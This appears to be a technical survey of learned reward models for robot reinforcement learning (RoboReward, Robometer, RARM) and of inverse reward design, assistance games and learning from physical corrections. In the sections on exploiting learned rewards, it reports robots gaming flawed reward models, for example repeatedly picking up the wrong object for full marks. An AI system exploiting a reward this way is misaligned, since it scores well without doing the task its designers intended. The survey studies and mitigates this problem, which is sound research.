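An ordinary vision-language model can roughly score progress on a task without any training on robots. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro what percentage of a task was complete in each of 30 frames from a video. With the frames in order, the percentages rose steadily whether or not the attempt was going well. The researchers therefore shuffled the frames so that the model had to rely on what each one showed. They kept the first frame in place because many videos also make sense backwards, and without a known starting point the model could mistake opening a drawer for closing one.

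They named the method Generative Value Learning and tested it by comparing the predicted percentages with the true order of the frames. A correlation of 1 means the percentages put the frames in exactly the right order. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one worked example of the task.

Ma and colleagues also used the percentages to train real robots, giving more weight to demonstrated actions that led to progress. Compared with plain imitation, this raised the success rate on four of seven tasks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two. On those two, the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress.

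The correlation has a serious weakness. A stopwatch would score a perfect 1 on every successful video because its reading always rises, so a reward model also needs testing on failed attempts.

### Making failures out of successes

Most large collections of robot recordings contain few failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created more from existing videos of successes by changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure at "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short, before the robot finished the task. Language models wrote the new instructions, and an automatic check discarded labels that did not fit the video. The researchers also added some real failures from earlier robot tests.

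The resulting model, also called RoboReward, gives one score at the end of an attempt, from 1 for no progress to 5 for complete success. It was trained on 45,072 examples. On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger of its two versions was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error among 22 models, all released by the end of 2025. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, by 0.91. Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller version's error from 0.85 to 1.45.

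A real robot arm then practiced two tasks by reinforcement learning, using the larger version's scores as its only reward. Its success rate rose from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the arm reached 75 percent on the first task and 90 percent on the second.

### Comparing one attempt with another

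A real failure is hard to label frame by frame, because the robot may make progress, lose it and recover. It is much easier to say that a failed attempt is worse than a successful one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failures that nobody had scored. The training data contained more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

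Robometer predicts progress in every frame, using the kind of time-based labels and rewound videos that ReWiND introduced. It also predicts whether the task is complete, and which of two attempts is better. Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*_progress + *L*_success + *L*_comparison

To compare two attempts, the network produces a number *s*, which it converts into a probability that the first attempt is better, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). The loss is −log σ(*s*) if the first attempt is better, and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) if the second is. If *s* is 2, the network gives the first attempt a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13 if the first attempt is better and 2.13 if the second is.

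Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a video that matches the instruction and a video of a different task, which also gets a progress label of zero throughout. In the rest, one video is a rewound version of the other. The network receives eight frames from each video, so it cannot use their length as a clue.

Liang and colleagues used videos from scenes outside the training data to test the effect of the comparisons. The ranking score in the table is the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. The last column shows the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures.

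| Training | Correlation with time in successes | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes, which confirms that a model can follow successful attempts almost perfectly and still be poor at telling them from failures.

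For the robot trials, the researchers started from π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that turns random noise into movements. They left π₀ unchanged and used reinforcement learning to choose the noise fed into it. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. After at most 45 minutes of practice, success rose from 20 to 85 percent on one task and from 20 to 70 percent on a two-stage task.

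With the smaller version of RoboReward, the robot reached 55 percent on the first task and stayed at 20 percent on the second. That model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Because the maximum score also ended the attempt, the program recorded a success and the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

### Four ways to collect failures

A robot in a new laboratory will fail in ways that even a million recordings may not cover. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) asked which additional failures are worth collecting. Their five tasks were putting a spoon on a plate, putting a roll of tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup into a box, and stacking cups. The table lists their sources of failures from most to least expensive per recording.

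| Source | How they got the failures | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | A person guided the arm through a deliberate mistake, reset the objects, and replayed the movement on camera | 5 |
| Robot attempts | π₀ tried the task, and the researchers kept whatever happened | About 20 |
| Human video | A person made deliberate mistakes by hand in the same scene | 20 |
| Simulation | A program replayed one successful movement in a digital copy of the scene and added errors, such as letting go too early | 30 |

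Each recording received a credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. People assigned the credits for the first three sources. The simulator calculated credits for its own recordings by counting milestones, such as touching, grasping and lifting the object.

The researchers then trained a separate copy of Robometer on each source. To test the copies, they collected a benchmark of 250 attempts, 50 per task, and had people give each attempt a credit. Two other robot policies made these attempts, so no attempt resembled the training data too closely.

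With five recordings per task, every source improved Robometer's scores on the benchmark. Kinesthetic teaching helped most. For ranking attempts, human video helped second most, ahead of the robot's own failures, even though it showed a hand instead of a gripper. The performance of Generative Value Learning, this time using GPT-4o, hardly changed when its prompt included examples from any of the sources.

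Training on more recordings sometimes made Robometer worse. Ten robot attempts per task worked about as well as five kinesthetic recordings, but twenty attempts made the model worse than it was before the extra training. Simulated failures also helped up to about ten per task, but 25 or more made it worse than before. The number of training steps grew with the number of recordings, so longer training may have caused the decline.

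### What the robot learned from each reward

The real arm practiced removing the lid, pouring, and stacking cups, starting from π₀. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each task for each reward. The average success rate was 40 percent with the unadapted Robometer and between 60 and 73 percent with the adapted versions. Kinesthetic teaching gave the highest rate.

Each average covers 60 trials, so the difference between 60 and 73 percent is only eight successes and could easily be chance. The results support the researchers' view that easily collected failures are competitive with ones that are harder to collect, but they do not show which source is best. The unadapted model's average also depends heavily on the lid task, where it succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent on pouring and 5 percent on the cups.

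The robot received each of these learned rewards together with a reward of −1 for every step until a person judged that it had succeeded. It never practiced with this human label alone in these trials, so they don't show how much a learned reward adds to it. The trials still allow a fair comparison between the learned rewards, because the label was the same for all of them.

### Half marks before the first move

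In cup stacking, practice with the unadapted reward reduced the success rate from 45 to 5 percent. On a benchmark video of this task, the model estimated progress at about 0.5 before the robot had moved any cup. Some cups were already stacked, and Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that the model was rewarding how the scene looked.

If the program simply added the predicted progress to the human label, each step scored at 0.5 gave the robot a reward of −0.5 instead of −1, which halved the incentive to finish quickly. But a constant score of 0.5 would not favor one movement over another. Success fell far below π₀'s original level even though the human label was correct, so the model probably also scored some useless movements above useful ones.

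In the pouring example, a person had given a failed attempt a credit of 0.4. The unadapted model's prediction rose to 0.77 because of the cup's motion alone. The version trained on kinesthetic failures ended close to 0.4. On the lid task, scores from all versions rose sharply when the lid came off, probably because this is an obvious visual change that coincides with success.

### Why successes cannot show what failure looks like

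In a successful pour, the cup tilts and its contents end up in the box. Suppose a network measures both, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two rise together in every successful recording. A score based on the tilt, a score based on the contents and the average of the two all fit the labels perfectly. If the robot then pours beside the box, the three scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. Training on one labeled miss would help rule out the wrong scores, which more successful pours would not do.

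The same ambiguity prevents demonstrations from identifying a single reward function. It is worse in video because many visible things change during a successful attempt.

Training on artificial failures corrects some of a reward model's wrong scores. A shortened pouring video shows both less tilt and less in the box, and a rewound one reverses both, so neither teaches the model to distinguish the cup's tilt from the amount in the box. Changing the instruction teaches the model to check which task the robot is doing, but not where the contents landed. To learn that, it needs a recording in which the cup tilts and the contents miss the box.

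### Why offline scores were a weak guide

Testing a reward model on a benchmark of stored videos takes much less effort than training a robot with it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared the results of both methods for 15 combinations of reward and task. The robot's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the benchmark's ranking score and 0.24 with its success-detection score, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.40 would account for only about 16 percent of the variation in robot success. The benchmark did show that the unadapted model was poor at cup stacking, so it can reveal a badly broken reward.

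Lee and colleagues found a much stronger correlation of 0.83 in simulation. They compared models at every stage of training, from untrained to fully trained, so the quality of the rewards varied widely. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues mostly compared models selected for doing well on the benchmark, so quality varied less. They also combined three tasks of different difficulty, and with 20 trials per result, chance had a larger effect.

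Another reason to expect a weak correlation is that a benchmark counts each error once, while a robot that practices with a reward will repeat whatever scores well. A model might score 95 of 100 stored attempts correctly and overrate the other five. If one of those five shows an easy action, such as tilting an empty cup, the robot may learn to do it every time.

### Robots that learn from wrong scores

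A robot exploits a learned reward when it learns through practice to score well without accomplishing the task. A clear case is a robot picking up the wrong object and receiving full marks from RoboReward. The drop in cup-stacking success is a likely one, although we can't tell from a success rate what the robot did instead.

Reward models may routinely overrate failures. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) reports tests of four learned reward models on successful and failed attempts at tasks that need precise alignment. Robometer recognized all 30 successes but only 6 of 30 failures. ReWiND also recognized every success but only one failure. Robo-Dopamine, another general-purpose reward model, identified 8 failures, and SARM identified 14.

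Liang and colleagues had reported much better results for Robometer. On 100 attempts at seven household tasks, it detected failures with an average score of 0.81, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. But they used different tasks from Li and colleagues, and they looked for stalls and drops in predicted progress rather than classifying whole attempts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss rare or subtle failures, and that it cannot detect contact forces or a weak grip until they cause something visible. A part a few millimeters out of place is similarly hard to detect.

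Li and colleagues' own method recognized all 30 failures. It links similar moments in different recordings of the same task and finds the shortest recorded path from each moment to a success. It had an advantage over a general-purpose model because it had data from the task itself, including failures.

### Withholding the reward when unsure

One remedy is to give no reward unless the model is confident. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, use one successful demonstration of the task as a reference. Their network, trained on ordinary videos, compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip of the reference. The best match gives an estimate of how far the robot has got. The robot receives a reward of 1 if two conditions hold, and otherwise nothing:

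- the match is stronger than a threshold, which the program sets by comparing the reference with itself;
- the matching clip comes later in the reference than any the robot has reached before.

Suppose the robot has reached 50 percent of the reference, and its latest frames best match a clip at 70 percent. If the match is strong, its progress rises to 70 percent and it earns a reward; otherwise, its progress stays at 50 percent and it earns nothing. A robot that waits or repeats the same movement also earns nothing, because it never gets past its previous best.

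The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot, again starting from π₀. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between hands | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

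RARM did best on every task. The robot almost never folded clothes successfully by chance, so the success-only reward gave it little to learn from. On the hand-over task, Robometer did considerably worse than the success-only reward, which is further evidence that misleading feedback can be worse than sparse feedback.

Yang and colleagues also compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt at folding. With RARM, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence threshold, it received 1.89 times as much. When they applied the same rule of rewarding only new progress to Robometer's predictions, it received 0.88 times as much. These results come from a single pair of attempts, but removing the threshold also slowed learning in simulation.

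The comparison with Robometer is somewhat uneven, because RARM had a demonstration of the task and Robometer works from an instruction. Since RARM relies on one demonstration, a robot that finds a different way to fold may not match it closely enough to earn any reward. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because the same view appears at several stages.

### Scoring movement and ignoring appearance

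The other remedy removes appearance from the reward. In *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and describes their positions relative to the object. A language model then writes a short program that turns these movements into a progress score. A numerical search adjusts the program's thresholds and weights to fit five demonstrations, and the language model revises the program based on the results.

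The robot's reward is a success signal plus potential-based shaping computed from the progress score. Under ordinary shaping, an attempt that lifts a light bulb and drops it at the end earns nearly the same total as one that never touches the bulb, because the gains and losses cancel. Xu and colleagues therefore add milestone bonuses, which the robot keeps even if its progress later falls. They prove that the bonuses do not change which policy is best, provided the success signal is correct.

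Xu and colleagues learned a reward for opening a box, then reused it after changing the scene. The robot had 30 minutes to learn each new version. With the box moved by five centimeters, it succeeded in 20 of 20 trials using their reward and 10 using a reward from ReWiND. With the box moved by ten centimeters, the results were 19 and 0, and with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, they were 15 and 2. With two new boxes, the robot succeeded in 18 and 17 trials using their reward and in none using ReWiND's. Xu and colleagues did not include Robometer or RoboReward in these tests.

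One of their simulated experiments also helps explain how five successes could be enough. They replaced the written program with a neural network that received the same tracked points and demonstrations. Correlation with time in successful attempts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99, but the score for ranking good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The language model had presumably contributed general knowledge about what the task requires that the five recordings did not contain. That knowledge can only help if the program tracks the right things. In a pouring task, for example, points on the cup would show its tilt but not where the contents went.

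## Treating a written reward or a push on the arm as evidence

A handwritten reward can leave out something important, such as where the contents of a cup end up, and a robot that maximizes the reward will ignore it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot later comes to some lava, it drives straight through because Alice's reward has no penalty for lava.

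### What Alice's reward reveals

The reward is a weighted sum of features, here the number of cells of each terrain on the robot's route. Let *v* be the weights Alice wrote and *w* the weights that would express what she really wants. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior, judged by the true weights, in the world she had in mind:

P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w* · μ(*v*))

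Here μ(*v*) is the average feature counts of a robot that follows *v* in Alice's test world, and β describes how good she is at writing rewards. This is noisy rationality again, applied to the choice of a reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights:

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w* · μ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

where *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w* · μ(*v*′)) over every reward *v*′ that Alice could have written.

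Suppose the robot can reach the gold over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass, and the true penalty for each dirt cell is 1. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass. If the true penalty for a grass cell is 3, the dirt and grass routes have total penalties of 6 and 12, and with β = 1 she writes the dirt-route reward 99.8 percent of the time. If the grass penalty is 1, the totals are 6 and 4, and she writes the dirt-route reward 12 percent of the time. Seeing her write the dirt-route reward therefore favors a grass penalty of 3 over 1 by about eight to one.

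Neither route contains lava, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero. Changing that weight from −10 to 10 does not affect *w* · μ(*v*) for any reward Alice could have written, so *Z*(*w*) stays the same. The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward. She wrote a weight of zero, but any other weight would have produced the same behavior in her tests.

Calculating *Z*(*w*) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward. The researchers either sampled some of the rewards or used a shortcut based on the taxi program's maximum-entropy method. In the shortcut, the robot computes how it would behave in Alice's test world under her reward, treats that behavior as if β people had demonstrated it, and infers a reward from those imaginary demonstrations.

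### Avoiding the lava

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each cell of dirt has a reward of −1, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. One route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and the other crosses eight cells of dirt. The average lava weight is 0, so the routes have expected rewards of −3 and −8, and a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the route through the lava.

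Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It draws a set of plausible weights *w*ᵢ and chooses

best route = argmax over routes of minᵢ *w*ᵢ · φ(route)

where φ(route) is the route's feature counts. The lava route now scores −13, and the robot goes around. In practice, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled set of weights rarely captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

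Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the engineer shifts all the feature values so that one action scores zero under every weighting, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every weighting. Measuring features relative to their averages in Alice's test world worked best. With that reference point, an uncertain robot tries to do what it would have done in the test world.

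The experiments used simulated grids. The training grids were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the test grids was lava. There were four versions:

- The robot had a detector for each terrain, including lava, but the designer had never considered lava.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
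- The robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The designer's reward came from fitting those measurements to scores of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- The robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target from the same measurements, and the designer's reward scored the classes.

Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. With two sensors, for instance, the robot that inferred the reward was cautious and headed for the target that both sensors recognized. Both kinds of robot did worse in the version with the classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

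No person wrote a reward for these experiments. In the versions with terrain detectors or paired sensors, a program picked the written reward at random. The results therefore support the reasoning about untested terrain, but not the assumption about how designers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a second pot of gold, as readily as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

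Designers can also reduce the uncertainty by considering more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of adjusting one reward until it works in all of them. The program treats each written reward as evidence of a single true reward. The researchers tested it with people, using grid tasks and motion planning for a seven-joint arm.

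### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Alice expected her robot to follow the reward as written. People who know that a robot is trying to infer their goal may act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game. The person knows the reward function and the robot starts with only a probability for each candidate reward function, but both receive the person's reward. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning is therefore rewarded when that person gets coffee, and does not learn to seek coffee for itself.

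Because the robot's later work also benefits the person, the person may accept a worse result now in order to teach the robot. In the researchers' example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The robot knows only that the two values add up to 1, and it initially considers every split equally likely.

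| Person makes | Worth | Robot infers a paperclip is worth | Robot makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0 to 0.5, so 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples. Making one paperclip and one staple instead lowers the value of the person's turn by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's turn by 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Without the robot, that choice would be sensible only at exactly 0.5.

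Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator performs as well as possible, so it would misread a teacher. But even a robot that makes this assumption can learn more from teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this on a grid with several areas of high reward. An expert goes straight to the best one and stays, so the robot learns little about the others. A teacher visits more than one. Their program picked teaching routes by maximizing

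*w* · φ(route) − η‖μ_w − φ(route)‖²

where μ_w is the feature counts the robot expects from someone with the true weights *w*, and η sets how much the teacher cares about matching them. Across 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features, the robot performed significantly better after teaching routes than after expert ones.

A computer chose those routes, so the experiment does not show that people teach this well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, cautions that performing a task well may be easier than teaching it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that expects teaching from a person who is just doing the task does worse than a robot that expects plain performance from a person who is teaching. This is a reason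 to build the second kind of robot when nobody knows how its users will behave.

### Learning from a push

A person can also correct a robot in the middle of a task. Suppose an arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, and somebody pushes it down. Many robot arms yield to a push like a spring and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that the push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward. Their robot responds in four steps:

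1. It measures the push and bends the rest of its planned path smoothly in that direction. The bent path is its estimate of what the person wants.
2. It adds up each feature, such as the mug's height, along both paths.
3. It updates its weights using the difference.
4. It plans a new path for the rest of the task.

The update rule is

*w*_new = *w* + α[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

where Φ is the feature totals and α sets how strongly the robot reacts. If the heights along the planned path add up to 5 and those along the bent path to 3.5, then with α = 0.1 the weight on height falls by 0.15. The robot then keeps the mug lower after the person lets go.

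The rule follows from noisy rationality. The robot assumes that people prefer paths with high rewards but also want to avoid effort, so

P(bent path | *w*) ∝ exp(*w* · Φ(bent path) − λ‖bent path − planned path‖²)

Approximating the normalizing constant around the planned path gives a log probability of *w* · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)] minus the effort term. The effort term does not depend on *w*, so the gradient is the difference in feature totals. The taxi program's gradient was similar, but it subtracted the average over all routes rather than the totals of one planned path.

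Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The three tasks were to make the arm hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded to a push and then returned to its plan. With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a better result, all with *p* < 0.0001. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

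| Rating | Returned to its plan | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The differences were large partly because the learning problem was easy. The robot's reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so the robot hardly had to work out which feature a push was meant to correct. Bajcsy and colleagues also chose the correct behavior themselves and showed it to the participants beforehand.

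With more features, a single push can change several. Somebody who pushes a cup down may also tilt it by accident, and the update rule treats the tilt as intended. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, limit this error by updating only the feature that the person was most likely trying to change. They also explain why the robot should learn a reward and not just a corrected path. If it learns a reward, a push towards one table will also make it move closer to a second table later in the task.

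### When no candidate explains the push

A more serious objection is that the person may care about something that is not on the robot's list. If the list contains only height and somebody twists the robot's wrist to level the cup, the twist will usually change the height slightly, and the robot will learn a preference about height that the person does not have. Keeping a probability for every candidate does not help, because the probabilities add up to one even if all the candidates are wrong. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, since it needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

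Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well it can explain the person at all. They use the factor β from noisy rationality, which normally describes how reliable people are. If a push looks inefficient for every purpose the robot knows about, β should be low. Their estimate is

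β = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

where *u* is the actual push, *u*\* is the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose only the downward part of a push affects the cup's height. A push of five units down and one sideways gives a difference of 26 − 25 = 1. A push of one unit down and five sideways gives 26 − 1 = 25, so β is 25 times smaller. The robot does this separately for each feature and then uses a softened update:

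*w*_new = *w* + α*p*[Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here *p* is the probability that a feature the robot knows about explains the push. The robot follows the original rule when *p* is 1 and learns nothing when *p* is 0. To relate β to *p*, the researchers first told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

Twelve more people then corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list of features lacked the relevant one. In those tasks, the softened update brought the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal one (*p* = 0.001), and its weights shifted less. When the list was complete, the softened update did not make the robot measurably worse. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the softened update, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they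 wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push about the cup's angle does not teach the robot to level the cup.

The researchers tested a similar method on full demonstrations. When 12 people moved the arm to keep the cup away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list, 10 of the demonstrations made the robot confident of the right goal. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every candidate. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

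Bobu and colleagues consider this their biggest limitation. A longer list of candidates makes it worse, because one of them is more likely to fit a push by coincidence, and only more varied corrections will reveal that the fit is a coincidence. The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a person who doesn't behave as noisy rationality assumes. When confidence is low, the robot can ignore the push or stop to ask what the person meant. The arm in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* went further and asked people to teach it a new feature.

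### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call the two-player game an assistance game, and much of the recent work makes it practical for larger problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible rewards. Its own game uses a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) replaces the fixed list with a set of goals in ordinary language. The program assigns each goal a probability and revises the set during a conversation. In three text-based settings, it followed people's preferences better than programs that relied on the conversation alone. The tests didn't involve a robot, but a changing list addresses the problem of the missing goal more directly than lower confidence does.

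Other work concerns what a program can compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Its algorithms guarantee a share of the best possible joint result that approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

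The written reward has received less attention. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats it as an imperfect, random reflection of the true reward. Unlike *Inverse Reward Design*, it assumes that the written reward depends on the agent's environment only through what the designer wants.

New work on corrections looks for information beyond the direction of a push. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) starts from a pretrained policy, which it leaves unchanged, and a person who adjusts the arm's movements with a handheld controller. The moment the person steps in indicates when the policy is becoming unreliable, and the adjustments indicate which directions of movement are worth exploring. The robot's action becomes

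*a* = *a*_policy + *g* · *Bz*

where *g* is 1 when the robot should correct itself and 0 otherwise, the columns of *B* are directions taken from the person's adjustments, and the robot learns the amounts *z*. This improves the behavior without inferring a reward.

Speech can identify the feature that a push leaves ambiguous. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify which features matter, and uses demonstrations to show how much they matter. Saying "keep it away from me" removes the confusion between body and laptop that misled Bobu's robot.

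Merker and colleagues estimate a separate β for each feature to judge how consistently the person attended to it, and their robot asks for more demonstrations of a neglected feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses similar gaps in attention to correct the robot's beliefs about the weights, then directs the person's attention to the neglected features when asking which of two movements they prefer.
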